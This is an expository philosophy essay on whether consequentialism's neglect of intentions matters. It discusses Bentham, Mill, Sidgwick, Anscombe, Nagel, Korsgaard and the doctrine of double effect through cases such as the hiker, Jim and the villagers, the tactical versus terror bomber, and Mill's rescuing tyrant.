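# Does it matter that consequentialism judges outcomes without regard to intentions?

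## The objection and the distinctions it depends on

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcome is compared with the alternatives. The best-known version is the classic utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who held that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Critics object that consequentialism ignores people's intentions, so a harm inflicted on purpose counts for no more than the same harm caused by accident. Consequentialists have several answers, and some philosophers reject the consequentialist test but don't want to replace it with one based on intentions.

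Two cases illustrate the objection. A rockfall breaks one hiker's leg, and on another trail an attacker breaks a second hiker's leg with an iron bar. Suppose that the two pains are equally intense and last equally long, that both legs heal equally well, and that the attacker feels little pleasure or pain. A hedonistic utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and pain, ranks the two situations as equally bad. If a ranger could prevent only one of the injuries, this utilitarian would have no reason to prefer either choice. If the rockfall were going to hurt slightly more, the utilitarian would say that the ranger should prevent it rather than the attack. On this view, a cruel pleasure also counts as much as an innocent one of the same size.

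The stipulations matter because real attacks leave people frightened of other people and real attackers often strike again, and a utilitarian counts both effects. With those differences removed, many people still think that something worse happened on the second trail. The objection is that the utilitarian's calculation leaves out whatever makes it worse.

### What the utilitarian ranks

The score of minus 10 applies to a state of affairs, meaning a way the world is or could be, such as a hiker lying on a trail with a broken leg. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) traces the basic disagreement between consequentialists and deontologists to the role of states of affairs. Consequentialists first assign value to states of affairs, then judge choices by the states of affairs they bring about. Deontologists hold that some choices are wrong however good their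 effects, and they judge choices by other standards.

The tie between the two hikers depends on hedonism, which a consequentialist can reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims and notes that most pairs of them are logically independent, so a theorist can keep some and drop others. "A hiker in pain after a rockfall" and "a hiker in pain after an attack" are different states of affairs, and a consequentialist who is not a hedonist could score the second at minus 12.

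Such a consequentialist has to be careful about where the extra two points come from. Frankena (1973), in *Ethics*, explains why theories of this type start from nonmoral good, which is anything good, such as pleasure, whose goodness does not depend on anyone having acted rightly or wrongly. A hiker's relief when the painkillers start to work is good in this sense. Frankena argues that a theory would be circular if it made the moral quality of an act depend on the moral quality of what the act brings about. The consequentialist with the minus 12 would be reasoning in the same kind of circle if the outcome were worse because the attack was wrong, and the attack were wrong because its outcome was worse. To avoid this, the consequentialist can point to a fact that can be described without moral words, such as that one person meant to hurt another, and claim that this fact makes the situation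 worse. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, but the claim is not circular.

Classic utilitarians also used a single ranking for everybody. A value is agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same reason, and agent-relative if the reason depends on who the agent is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a phone call that would make the caller's friend happy. If the reason to call is that it would make *someone* happy, the friendship is incidental, and a stranger who would enjoy the call as much would supply just as strong a reason. If the reason is that it would make *the caller's own friend* happy, the stranger does not supply it. Thomas Nagel gave this a formal test. Let p stand for any person and A for any event:

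- Agent-neutral: if A will make someone happy, then p has reason to promote A.
- Agent-relative: if A will make p's friend happy, then p has reason to promote A.

A reason is agent-relative if p, the person who has it, appears in the "if" clause, and agent-neutral otherwise. In the trail example, the agent-neutral badness of a broken leg gives the ranger, the attacker and any passer-by the same reason to prevent it. Someone who believes in agent-relative value can add that the attacker, unlike the ranger, has a further reason not to be the one who breaks the leg.

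### Intention, foresight and motive

An intention is what an agent aims at, either as an end or as a means to an end. A foreseen side effect is a result the agent expects but does not aim at in either way. Bentham drew this line himself, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), using the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot during a stag hunt. Bentham varied the story:

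- Tyrrel never thinks of the king's death, or sees no danger of it. The killing is unintentional.
- Tyrrel aims at a stag, sees that the arrow is as likely to kill the king as the stag, and shoots anyway. Bentham called this killing "obliquely" intentional.
- Tyrrel kills the king out of hatred, for the pleasure of destroying him. The death is the end at which he aims.
- Tyrrel kills the king in order to plunder the body. The death is his means.

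Bentham counted the oblique case as a type of intention, whereas most current writers would say that Tyrrel foresaw the king's death as a risk and intended only the stag's. Both draw the same contrast between foreseeing a result, which is having a belief about it, and intending it, which is being set on bringing it about. Intending a result also differs from causing it, since a person can try to kill and fail, or kill by accident.

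A motive is the feeling or concern that moves an agent to form an intention. Bentham described motives as the causes of intentions, and his last two variations show the difference. Tyrrel intends the king's death in both, but he acts from hatred in one and greed in the other. Bentham gave intentions no value of their own, because he argued that, strictly speaking, only pain and pleasure are good or bad in themselves, and everything else is good or bad because of its effects. He thought that calling an intention good because it came from a good motive was a figurative and less proper way of talking.

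### Outcome, act and agent

Someone who insists that the attack was worse than the rockfall could be answering any of three questions: how bad the outcome is, whether the act was permissible, or how we should judge the person who did it. Frankena sorts moral and other evaluative judgments in much the same way. Some concern the nonmoral value of things such as experiences, some concern actions ("What he did was wrong"), and some concern people, including their motives and characters ("His motive was good").

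With a rockfall, we can judge only the outcome. Hurka observes in *Value Theory* (2014) that events nobody chose and nobody could have prevented cannot be right or wrong, though they can still be good or bad in themselves. A utilitarian can therefore score the pain from an attack and the pain from a rockfall both at minus 10 and still judge only the attack wrong. The attack was wrong because the attacker could have walked on, which would have scored 0, while the rocks had no alternatives. Critics who say utilitarians cannot tell a crime from a landslide confuse the value of an outcome with the rightness of an act.

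The complaint is stronger in the case of a third hiker. A careful climber steps on a stone that nobody could have known was loose, and it falls and breaks this hiker's leg. The climber could have stepped elsewhere, so the comparison is again minus 10 against 0. If actual consequences determine whether an act is wrong, the climber acted wrongly for exactly the same reason as the attacker.

Some utilitarians accept this but distinguish between the two people when they judge the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. These utilitarians hold that buying the ticket was wrong but call it "blameless wrongdoing", because Alice had good motives and could not have foreseen the crash. They consider her state of mind when judging her but not when judging the act.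 This is consistent, although many people will think it an odd use of "wrong".

Non-consequentialists can also separate the questions this way. In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, a review of T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Allan Gibbard describes a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the good publicity. Morality requires sparing the man, so the act is permissible, but the tyrant's reasons are bad. In *The Doing and the Deed*, Sandis (2017) describes two people who give the same amount to a charity for hens, one to impress an acquaintance and the other to help rescue battery hens. Sandis argues that since both do the same thing, it is hard to see how intention could affect whether *that thing* is right. Intention does affect how we assess each person's doing of it. A critic can resist this argument by describing what people do more finely. On the critic's description,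 the attacker hurts someone on purpose and the climber does not, so the two have not done the same thing.

Consequentialists also disagree about which consequences make an act wrong, and one of their answers makes intention relevant again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the answers using three cases in which a member of a family serves rotten meat and somebody gets sick. Don, the son, feeds it to his little sister because he doesn't know enough about food to realise that it could make her ill. Bob, the father, feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he isn't paying attention, though he could easily have noticed the rot. Carol, the mother, notices the rot but serves the meat anyway because she doesn't want to buy more, and hopes that nobody will get sick. The table adds Alice and the attacker, and gives the verdict on each act according to which consequences count.

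| | Actual | Likely | Foreseeable by the agent | Foreseen | Intended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice (bus ticket) | wrong | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| Don (cannot know) | wrong | wrong | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| Bob (fails to notice) | wrong | wrong | wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| Carol (notices, hopes) | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | not wrong |
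| The attacker | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The climber belongs in Alice's row, so a consequentialist can avoid condemning the climber by moving one column to the right, without mentioning intention. A theorist who used the last column, judging acts only by their intended consequences, would clear Carol, who does not want her children to be ill and merely puts up with the risk. Few people would want that result. A critic who thinks that intention matters therefore needs to say that it matters alongside foresight rather than instead of it.

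Moving between columns also doesn't change the outcome. The hedonist still scores the hiker's pain at minus 10, whichever consequences determine whether the attack was right. Choosing a different column therefore doesn't address the complaint that an inflicted pain is worse to have in the world than an accidental one. Someone with that complaint has to argue directly about the value of states of affairs.

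### The main positions

Intention-centred critics think an agent's intention can by itself make an act wrong. Many of them accept double effect, the principle that one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good when one could not cause it as a means to the same good. Utilitarians who follow Mill give intention indirect weight, through its effects and what it indicates about the person's likely behaviour. Other consequentialists change the ranking of outcomes, for example by counting a killing as worse than an accidental death, or by letting each agent rank outcomes from their own position. *Consequentialism* (2020) reports that some of them, the "consequentializers", think they can restate every plausible moral theory in this form. Deed-centred theorists, of whom Scanlon is the most prominent, hold that permissibility depends on what someone does, to whom and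 with what justification. They use the agent's state of mind to judge the agent rather than the act.

Consequentialists and their opponents sometimes hold similar views on whether intentions affect permissibility. Saemi (2009), in *Intention and permissibility*, divides the literature on permissibility into subjectivist and objectivist views. Subjectivists hold that people act permissibly if they believe that their conduct is necessary for a moral purpose. Objectivists hold that permissibility depends on whether a reason in fact justifies the conduct, whatever the agent believed. Saemi counts Scanlon as a moderate objectivist and argues for a position between the two views. On this classification, a utilitarian who judges acts by their actual consequences is close to Scanlon, who rejects utilitarianism. Both would say that the attacker's aim is not what makes breaking the hiker's leg impermissible,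 but they would disagree about what does.

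## The case that aiming at harm is worse than foreseeing it

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe coined the word "consequentialism" as a criticism. In 1956 she had tried and failed to stop Oxford University from giving an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who as US president had authorised the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. As Cremaschi recounts in *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions*, she thought the philosophy taught at Oxford had helped her colleagues to see Truman as someone who had signed a piece of paper rather than killed innocent people. In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) traced this problem to Henry Sidgwick, particularly to what he had written about intention.

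### The charge against Sidgwick

Sidgwick defined intention so broadly that people intend every result they foresee of their voluntary acts. On this definition, a commuter who knows that driving wears down tyres intends to wear them down. Anscombe thought the definition was plainly wrong, but she noticed that Sidgwick could drop it and still hold that people are as responsible for a bad result they merely foresaw as for one they aimed at. She admitted that this view of responsibility sounds edifying, presumably because it stops people from shrugging off harm they knew they would do. But she thought it ended up excusing terrible acts.

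Her example is a man who is responsible for supporting a child. It would be bad of him to stop because he no longer wanted to pay. It would also be bad of him to stop in order to force somebody else to do something, even something admirable. Now he has to choose between doing something disgraceful and going to prison, and if he goes to prison the support will stop. Cavanaugh (2015), in *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe*, fills in the story with a journalist who pays for his granddaughter's schooling. A court orders him to name a confidential source, and he will go to jail if he refuses. With those details, Anscombe's argument runs as follows:

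1. If the journalist is equally responsible for foreseen and intended results, then going to jail counts against him as heavily as deliberately abandoning the girl would.
2. Betraying the source is bad, but it may be less bad than deliberately abandoning her. He will therefore lean towards betraying the source.
3. Once he thinks in this way, the only reasonable thing for him to consider is what he expects to happen. Perjury is a more disgraceful act than the others, but if he expects it to do no great harm, he can lie to the court.
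4. If the lie then does great harm, he can say that he didn't foresee it, and by his own standard he isn't responsible.

Anscombe concluded that, on Sidgwick's view, people can "exculpate" themselves from the results of the most disgraceful actions if they can make a case that they did not foresee those results. She held instead that people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad actions and get no credit for any good consequences of those actions, but are not responsible for the bad consequences of their good actions.

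The last two steps are weaker than Anscombe supposed. Someone could hold people equally responsible for foreseen and intended results and still think that perjury is bad in itself. They would then weigh its badness along with everything else. Cavanaugh tries to close this gap by arguing that intention gives an act its character, so anyone who ignores intention loses the idea of an act that is bad in itself. His argument works well for lying, since a lie is by definition meant to deceive, but less well for killing, which we can describe without mentioning anyone's aim.

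The step about excuses applies only to people who judge an act by the consequences the agent actually foresaw. A consequentialist who counts foreseeable consequences would still condemn a perjurer who should have foreseen the harm.

### Sidgwick, Bentham and Mill

Anscombe thought that Sidgwick's move explained the difference between an older utilitarianism and the consequentialism of every English academic moral philosopher after him. Cremaschi disputes this history. He points out that Sidgwick wrote in the seventh edition of *The Methods of Ethics* that judgments of right and wrong strictly concern intentions, as distinct from motives, and that duty is mainly, though not only, a matter of intending certain external effects. Sidgwick had blurred motive and intention in the first edition, and Cremaschi suspects that Anscombe was using an early edition.

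This doesn't help Sidgwick much, because the same passage of the seventh edition contains the thesis Anscombe attacked. In it, Sidgwick recommends counting all foreseen consequences as intended, whether certain or only probable, and adds that we can't escape responsibility for bad ones by pleading that we didn't want them.

Cremaschi has a stronger objection when he asks why Anscombe blamed Sidgwick rather than Bentham, who had already called a merely foreseen killing "obliquely" intentional. He notes that William Whewell, a Victorian critic of utilitarianism, had accused Bentham of justifying disgraceful acts by their desirable results. In Cremaschi's account, Mill then softened the doctrine as a tactical response to Whewell's attack. If that is right, utilitarians had become willing to excuse anything before the change that Anscombe saw between Mill and Sidgwick. Her argument against the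 thesis still doesn't depend on who held it first.

Anscombe exempted Mill because he assumed that rules based on utility had already settled cases such as murder and theft, so nobody should calculate the consequences of a particular act of that kind. She still called his position stupid, because almost any act fits several descriptions and so falls under several rules. Sandis (2020), in *Modern Moral Philosophy Before and After Anscombe*, attributes the exemption to Anscombe's belief that Mill had distinguished intended from foreseen consequences, and to Mill's view that utility never conflicts with justice.

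Anscombe counted W. D. Ross as a consequentialist, although he thought that acts can be wrong in themselves, regardless of their results. She did so because, as she read him, he allowed that the national interest could outweigh the wrong of condemning an innocent person. (Cremaschi thinks that she misread him.) Her definition of a consequentialist therefore covers anyone who thinks that good enough consequences could justify any act. Ross fits that definition but not the usual one today, which makes rightness depend only on outcomes.

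Sandis doubts that Mill deserved his exemption. Mill wrote that stealing food or medicine to save a life may be a duty, and that people then say the theft was not unjust. If Mill calls an act just whenever utility requires it, his promise never to permit an injustice doesn't rule out any such act.

### Bans that a person can always obey

Anscombe also insisted on the distinction because she believed that some acts, such as killing the innocent, are wrong whatever the consequences of refusing. On Frey's (2020) reading, the need for such absolute prohibitions unifies *Modern Moral Philosophy*. People must always be able to obey an absolute ban, and they could not always obey a ban on bringing about deaths.

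The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case that shows why. Jim, on a botanical expedition, wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, chosen at random, as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one of the villagers himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he declines, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty.

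If Jim were as responsible for the deaths he foresees as for those he intends, he would be a killer whatever he did, and he could only compare the number of deaths. Cavanaugh quotes Anscombe's answer to cases like this from her essay "War and Murder". She argued that a man is not a murderer if the death is neither his aim nor his chosen means, and if his only alternative is to do something absolutely forbidden. Cavanaugh concludes that, on Anscombe's view, Jim should refuse to shoot.

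In a 1982 address, Anscombe observed that when people build roads and fast vehicles or send ships across the sea, some deaths are predictable. An absolute ban on causing death would forbid these ordinary activities, but a ban on intentional killing would not.

This is a strong argument that anyone who believes in absolute bans needs the distinction between intending and foreseeing. But it gives no reason to believe in the bans, and Cavanaugh admits that consequentialists will probably not find it convincing. They need a reason to think that aiming at a harm is worse than foreseeing one of the same size.

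### Twisting a child's arm

Thomas Nagel offered an explanation that doesn't require absolute bans. He gave an early version in *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979) and developed it in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). His example begins with a car crash on a lonely road on a winter night that leaves the passengers badly injured. The motorist runs to an isolated house and asks to borrow the car in the garage. The old woman there is terrified and locks herself in the bathroom, leaving her small grandchild outside. The motorist can't find the keys. The woman might say where they are if the motorist twisted the child's arm outside the bathroom door.

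A twisted arm is a much smaller evil than leaving badly injured people without a hospital. If only outcomes mattered, the motorist's decision would be easy, but most people find it hard. Treating the child's pain as a greater evil doesn't explain the difficulty well. Suppose that getting the passengers to hospital is worth 100 and the child's pain scores minus 5. To make the decision hard, we would have to lower the child's score to something like minus 100. But then anyone who could prevent a *stranger* from twisting a child's arm would have reason to leave the passengers on the road to do it, and few people believe that. Nagel concluded that if there is a special reason not to twist the arm, it is agent-relative, a reason for the motorist in particular.

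He then asked what aiming at a result adds to knowingly producing it, and answered that a person who aims at something is guided by it. The motorist who twists the child's arm has to keep track of the child's pain and adjust to it. If it doesn't hurt, the motorist must twist harder or try the other arm. When the child cries "Stop, it hurts!", the pain the child gives as a reason to stop is the motorist's reason to go on. A motorist who instead finds the keys and drives off, knowing that the noise of the engine will frighten the child, has no reason to change anything if the child turns out to be calm.

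Nagel thought that evil, by definition, should repel us. If our actions are guided by an evil at all, they should be guided towards getting rid of it. People who aim at evil, even as a means, are steering towards something they ought to steer away from, which Nagel compared to "swimming head-on against the normative current". Many people think it wrong to use an evil means when a neutral means with equally bad side effects is available, but hardly anyone thinks that we must prefer a good means to a neutral one with slightly better side effects. Nagel's account explains this difference, because people who aim at something good are not steering towards what they should avoid, so their aim gives no grounds for a prohibition.

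Nagel himself raised the obvious objection that the motorist is guided by the overall good. The pain is only a step towards getting the passengers to hospital, and if the old woman called out the location of the keys, the motorist would stop at once. Nagel accepted that this is how things look from outside, where the motorist is choosing the better of two states of the world. He replied that people also act, each from a particular position, and from the motorist's position the immediate task is to hurt a child. He called the conflict between the two viewpoints a true dilemma with no natural resolution, and said that his explanation of the special reason casts some doubt on whether the reason is valid.

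An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* raises a further problem. A dentist probes a patient's teeth and says "tell me where it hurts". She is guided by pain just as Nagel described, since she moves on to the next tooth if the patient feels nothing. Yet she does nothing wrong. So being guided by pain can't be enough to make an act wrong. The dentist and the motorist seem to differ in their attitude towards the person who feels the pain.

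### The victim's complaint

Korsgaard (1993) argues in *The Reasons We Can Share* that Nagel misidentified what makes the motorist's act wrong. Following Kant, she holds that the motorist wrongs the child by treating the child as a mere means. To treat people as mere means is to treat them in a way they could not possibly consent to. Force, coercion and deception all fail this test. People who are forced get no chance to consent, people who are deceived don't know what they are consenting to, and people who are coerced consent only because of pressure they would reject. The dentist passes because her patient has agreed to the examination.

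Korsgaard uses an example of a lie to argue that aiming at evil is not the essential thing. Suppose I predict that if I tell the truth, three of you will tell lies that you shouldn't tell, so I lie to you to keep you honest. I am not aiming at anything bad for you, and I may even be protecting you from going wrong. But I am managing you as if you were inferior creatures, and you could not consent to that. Korsgaard thinks this lie is wrong for the same reason as twisting the child's arm.

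Her second argument concerns the victim's right to object. If someone has an agent-relative reason to climb Kilimanjaro and doesn't bother, other people might think this irrational, but it is none of their business. If the motorist's reason not to twist the child's arm were agent-relative in the same way, the child could notice that the motorist was ignoring a reason but would have no grounds for complaint, which is absurd. Korsgaard concludes that the agent and the victim share the reason. It arises from the relation between them, when the victim asks "How would you like it if someone did that to you?"

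Korsgaard traces Nagel's difficulties to an assumption he shared with the utilitarians, that morality's business is to bring something about. On that assumption, it is puzzling that anyone should have a reason not to twist an arm that isn't equally a reason to stop others from twisting one. She thinks morality is about how people should relate to one another. To her it matters a great deal whether we prevent a wrong by talking someone out of it or by tricking them, while someone who cares only about results would see this as a difference in method.

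Korsgaard's account handles the dentist case better than Nagel's does. It also changes the critic's objection to consequentialism, which is now that the attacker on the hiking trail wronged the hiker because the hiker could never have agreed to be treated that way, not simply because the attacker aimed to cause pain.

### The conditions of double effect

The principle of double effect is the traditional way of turning these ideas into a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits it to Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, who used it to justify killing in self-defence. An act of self-defence can have two effects, saving one's own life and killing the attacker, and Aquinas held that it is lawful if one intends only the first. He added that a defender who uses more violence than necessary acts unlawfully. Later Catholic writers generalised this into a list of conditions.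 In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, a person may do something with a good and a bad effect only if:

1. the act itself is good or at least indifferent;
2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means of producing the good one;
4. there is a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

The standard illustration compares two bombers. A tactical bomber attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will also kill people in the houses next to it. A terror bomber attacks the houses to kill civilians and break the enemy's will to fight. If each raid is certain to kill 200 civilians and shorten the war by a month, and neither has any other effects, a utilitarian would score them equally.

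The fourth condition doesn't distinguish the two bombers. If shortening the war by a month is a serious enough reason to cause 200 deaths in one case, it is also serious enough in the other. The first condition is little help either, because whether the terror bomber's act meets it depends on whether we describe the act as dropping bombs or as killing civilians.

The conditions about intention and means do separate the two bombers. If everyone in the houses had left the night before, the tactical bomber would be relieved and would bomb the factory as planned, but the terror bomber would have to look for people somewhere else. He is guided by the deaths, as the motorist is guided by the child's pain. Defenders of double effect conclude that terror bombing is wrong and that tactical bombing can be permissible.

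Korsgaard's idea of consent could not by itself distinguish the two raids, because the civilians consent to neither. She would have to say that only the terror bomber *uses* them, and whether he does depends on his plan, so her account would still rely on intention. Some critics argue that it is often unclear whether a harm is part of an agent's means or only very closely connected to them. Others, including Scanlon and Judith Jarvis Thomson, deny that a bomber's plan can make his raid impermissible.

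People who accept double effect disagree about whether harming people as a means is always forbidden. In traditional Catholic versions, the ban on intentionally killing the innocent is absolute. In weaker, secular versions, harming people as a means requires a stronger justification than causing the same harm as a side effect. Someone with this view might accept 200 deaths next to a factory to shorten the war by a month, but demand a much larger benefit before allowing anyone to kill 200 people on purpose.

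### What double effect doesn't permit

Double effect permits a harm only if it is proportionate as well as unintended, though people often overlook the need for proportion. A doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could truthfully say that she aimed only at relieving the pain, and she would still have acted terribly. Anscombe made the same point about her own "principle of side effects". She wrote that where people must not aim at someone's death, causing it "does not necessarily incur guilt", which leaves open when they may cause it.

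Most defenders also require agents to keep the harm as small as they can. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that those who cause harm as a side effect must be willing to take on extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce it. On this view, a tactical bomber who could spare half the civilians by flying lower, at some danger to himself, has to fly lower. The rules of customary humanitarian law published by the International Committee of the Red Cross similarly require armed forces to take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian deaths, to give effective warning unless circumstances don't permit it, and to move civilians away from military targets as far as is feasible. Philosophers rarely mention these duties when they describe the tactical bomber, so the usual conclusion that he acts permissibly is premature.

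Double effect is also different from the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Nagel stressed that the same objection would apply if the motorist stood by, for the same purpose, while somebody else twisted the child's arm. The motorist would then be allowing the pain but still aiming at it.

Intending harm is not always wrong. Surgeons who amputate a limb to save a life intend to remove the limb. They can regret the disability that follows and still be right to operate.

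People also can't choose their intentions at will. In "War and Murder", Anscombe complained that some Catholic thinkers treated an intention as a private mental act, so that you could make an action lawful by "making a little speech to yourself" about what you really meant to do. She thought the facts about the means a person chooses determine what that person intends. A terror bomber can't make the deaths a side effect by telling himself that he only wants peace. She had held a similar view since she was an undergraduate, and in a 1939 pamphlet she rejected the argument that double effect excused attacks on civilians.

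The most familiar medical example also has a factual problem. Writers often say that a doctor may give a dying patient opioids to relieve pain while foreseeing that the drugs will shorten the patient's life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, palliative care specialists regard the idea that the drugs shorten life as a myth, because opioids rarely depress breathing when doctors use them appropriately. Believing the myth can lead doctors to give dying patients too little pain relief.

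### The charge of keeping one's hands clean

If Jim refuses to shoot, twenty people die instead of one, and Jim can say that he killed nobody. This looks self-absorbed to many readers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the idea behind theories that support such a refusal as a duty to keep "our own moral house in order", and reports that this focus on the self strikes critics as morally unattractive. Anscombe's reply that Jim is no murderer doesn't answer the criticism, because a critic can agree with her and still object that he let nineteen more people die to avoid killing someone himself.

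Part of the charge rests on a misunderstanding, because defenders of the ban aren't recommending that people minimise their own wrongdoing. Suppose the motorist knew that twisting one child's arm today was the only way to avoid twisting five children's arms tomorrow. Someone who wanted the cleanest possible record would twist the one arm, but defenders of the ban say that the motorist still must not do it. However, this answer also makes the ban look stranger. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Korsgaard quotes, said that such restrictions have "an apparent air of irrationality", because they forbid a person to do one wrong even to prevent more wrongs of the same kind.

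Korsgaard's account supports a better reply. A motorist who stops when the child shouts "Stop!" is responding to the child. The reason to stop comes from the child's claim not to be used, and the motorist need not be thinking about guilt or innocence. A person who refuses to torture someone is normally thinking about the victim, so it would be odd to call the refusal self-absorbed.

The reply is less helpful to Anscombe, as Jim's case shows. In Williams's telling, the villagers beg Jim to accept the captain's offer. Korsgaard imagines the oldest villager asking Jim to shoot him and forgiving him in advance. She thinks this helps because, roughly, Jim doesn't use someone as a mere means if that person consents. If Jim still refuses, he can't say it is out of respect for the old man's claim. Anscombe would need another reason for him to refuse, and hers was that the prohibition on murder is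 part of the bedrock of Christian ethics. To someone who doesn't share that ethic, Jim's refusal would look much more like keeping his hands clean.

Korsgaard also considers the opposite case, in which the villagers are pacifists who would rather die than ask an innocent man to commit violence. They ask Jim to go home and tell people what happened. Now refusing to shoot respects what they want, and shooting one of them to save the rest would be slightly paternalistic.

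The hardest case for Korsgaard is one in which the villager whom Jim would shoot objects and the other nineteen want to live. The nineteen have a complaint too, but it is against Pedro and the captain, who are about to kill them. A consequentialist will answer that the nineteen would rather be alive than have a complaint against the right person. Korsgaard can reply that harms to different people don't add up, so the nineteen deaths can't be summed to outweigh what Jim would do to the one. That protects the villager who objects, but if deaths never add up, it is hard to explain why a rescuer who could save either nineteen people or one, without using anybody, should save the nineteen.

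## The utilitarian reply that intentions matter through their effects

Bentham and Mill both thought that a person's state of mind matters because of what it leads to and what it reveals. Bentham devoted chapters to intentions, motives and dispositions, and Mill said that utilitarian thinkers had taken more pains over the difference between intention and motive than over any other point. Critics reply that this view makes malice important for the wrong reason.

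### Bentham on malice and good intentions

Bentham thought that people who talk about "good intentions" usually mean good motives. He himself called an intention good if the results that seemed likely to the agent would have been good. His example in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* is a man who prosecutes you out of malice for a crime he believes you committed, although you are innocent. People would call his motive bad, and the results are bad because you suffer shame, anxiety and perhaps a punishment. Yet Bentham said that we could call the man's intention good, because if the facts had been as he believed, he would have brought a criminal to justice and made everyone else safer.

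Bentham argued that no motive is bad in itself. He took a motive to be the prospect of gaining some pleasure or avoiding some pain, and he judged motives, like intentions, only by their effects. The same motive can have very different effects. In Bentham's examples, curiosity leads a boy to read an improving book, spin a top or let a mad ox loose in a crowd. We call the motive "industry" when a man ploughs a field for money and "lucre" when he kills somebody for money, but Bentham thought it was the same motive. He complained that words such as "lust" and "avarice" already express disapproval, so saying that avarice led to something good sounds like a contradiction.

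Bentham made no exception for cruelty. In a footnote, he wrote that the pleasure of imagining an enemy's pain is a "wretched pleasure", but that "taken by itself" it is good, and as good as any other pleasure that is no more intense. On his view, then, malice must be wrong only because of what it leads people to do.

### The tyrant who rescues his enemy

Mill stated the general doctrine that the motive has nothing to do with the morality of an action, though it has much to do with the worth of the agent. He wrote that someone who saves a person from drowning does what is morally right, whether he acts from duty or in the hope of payment. Sverdlik, in *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, calls this passage perhaps the most famous utilitarian treatment of the subject.

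The clergyman J. Llewellyn Davies objected with the case of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls him out to inflict "more exquisite tortures" on him. Davies asked whether it would be helpful to call that rescue a morally right action. He also described a man who betrays a friend's trust because keeping it would fatally injure the friend or someone close to the friend. He asked whether a utilitarian must call this betrayal a crime, just as if the man had acted from the meanest motive.

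In a footnote to the second edition of *Utilitarianism*, Mill answered that Davies had confused motive with intention. The tyrant and a kind rescuer differ in their acts as well as their motives, because the tyrant's rescue is only the "necessary first step" of an act far more atrocious than leaving the man to drown. Mill added that no utilitarian would have disagreed if Davies had said that the rightness of a rescue depends on the intention. In Mill's view, the morality of an action depends *entirely* on the intention, which is what the agent wills to do. The motive is the feeling that makes him will it. When the motive makes no difference to the act, it makes none to the morality, though it makes a great difference to our opinion of the agent, especially if it shows a habit of mind likely to lead to useful or hurtful actions.

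The man who betrays his friend is an awkward case for Mill, and the footnote doesn't deal with it. In the passage Davies objected to, Mill had said that a man who betrays a trusting friend is guilty of a crime "even if his object be to serve another friend". An object is something a person aims at, so by the footnote's definitions it belongs to the intention and should count. The paid rescuer causes a similar problem. He plans to save the man and collect some money, just as the tyrant plans to save the man and torture him. Mill needs a reason why the tyrant's further plan changes the act and the paid rescuer's doesn't. A utilitarian will naturally say that torture makes an enormous difference to someone's happiness and a small payment makes very little. But then the moral difference between the two acts depends on the results each man intends.

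The remark about a first step can also mean two things. The tyrant may perform one long act that begins with the rescue and ends with the torture, or the rescue may be a different act from the start because he has a different intention. Dancy (2000), in *Mill's Puzzling Footnote*, considers several interpretations of the note. Ridge (2002), in *Mill's Intentions and Motives*, thinks that Mill distinguished actions by their intentions, and reports that Dancy reads the tyrant case in a similar way. Ridge cites *A System of Logic*, where Mill wrote that an action consists of the intention to produce an effect together with the effect itself. If so, the tyrant and the kind rescuer are already doing different things while each is pulling a man out of the water.

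Ridge also sees a difficulty with this reading. He compares counting actions to counting books. If Hume's *Treatise* is the only thing on a desk, we can say that there is one book on it or, since Hume divided the work into three books, three. Which count we choose matters little. But Mill makes right and wrong depend on how we count actions, so he has to explain why we should distinguish them by intention and not by motive.

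### Scoring the rescue

Suppose that the rest of the drowning man's life would be worth 100 and that a death by torture would score minus 200. Leaving him to drown scores 0. The tyrant is 95 per cent likely to carry out his plan, and if anything stops him the man goes free. The expected score of his rescue is:

0.95 × (−200) + 0.05 × 100 = −185

Now suppose a stranger who hopes for a reward pulls the man out instead. There is a 1 per cent chance that the tyrant's soldiers will come by and seize him, so the rescue has an expected score of 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−200) = 97. The table compares each rescue with leaving the man to drown.

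| Rescuer and outcome | Expected score | Verdict by expected results | Actual score | Verdict by actual results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stranger; the man goes free | +97 | right | +100 | right |
| Stranger; soldiers seize the man | +97 | right | −200 | wrong |
| Tyrant; he tortures the man | −185 | wrong | −200 | wrong |
| Tyrant; he dies before the torture | −185 | wrong | +100 | right |

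The two tests give different answers about the unlucky stranger and the tyrant who dies. Judged by actual results, the tyrant who has a heart attack on the way to the dungeon did the right thing when he pulled his enemy out of the sea. He never tortured the man, so on this test he hasn't wronged him.

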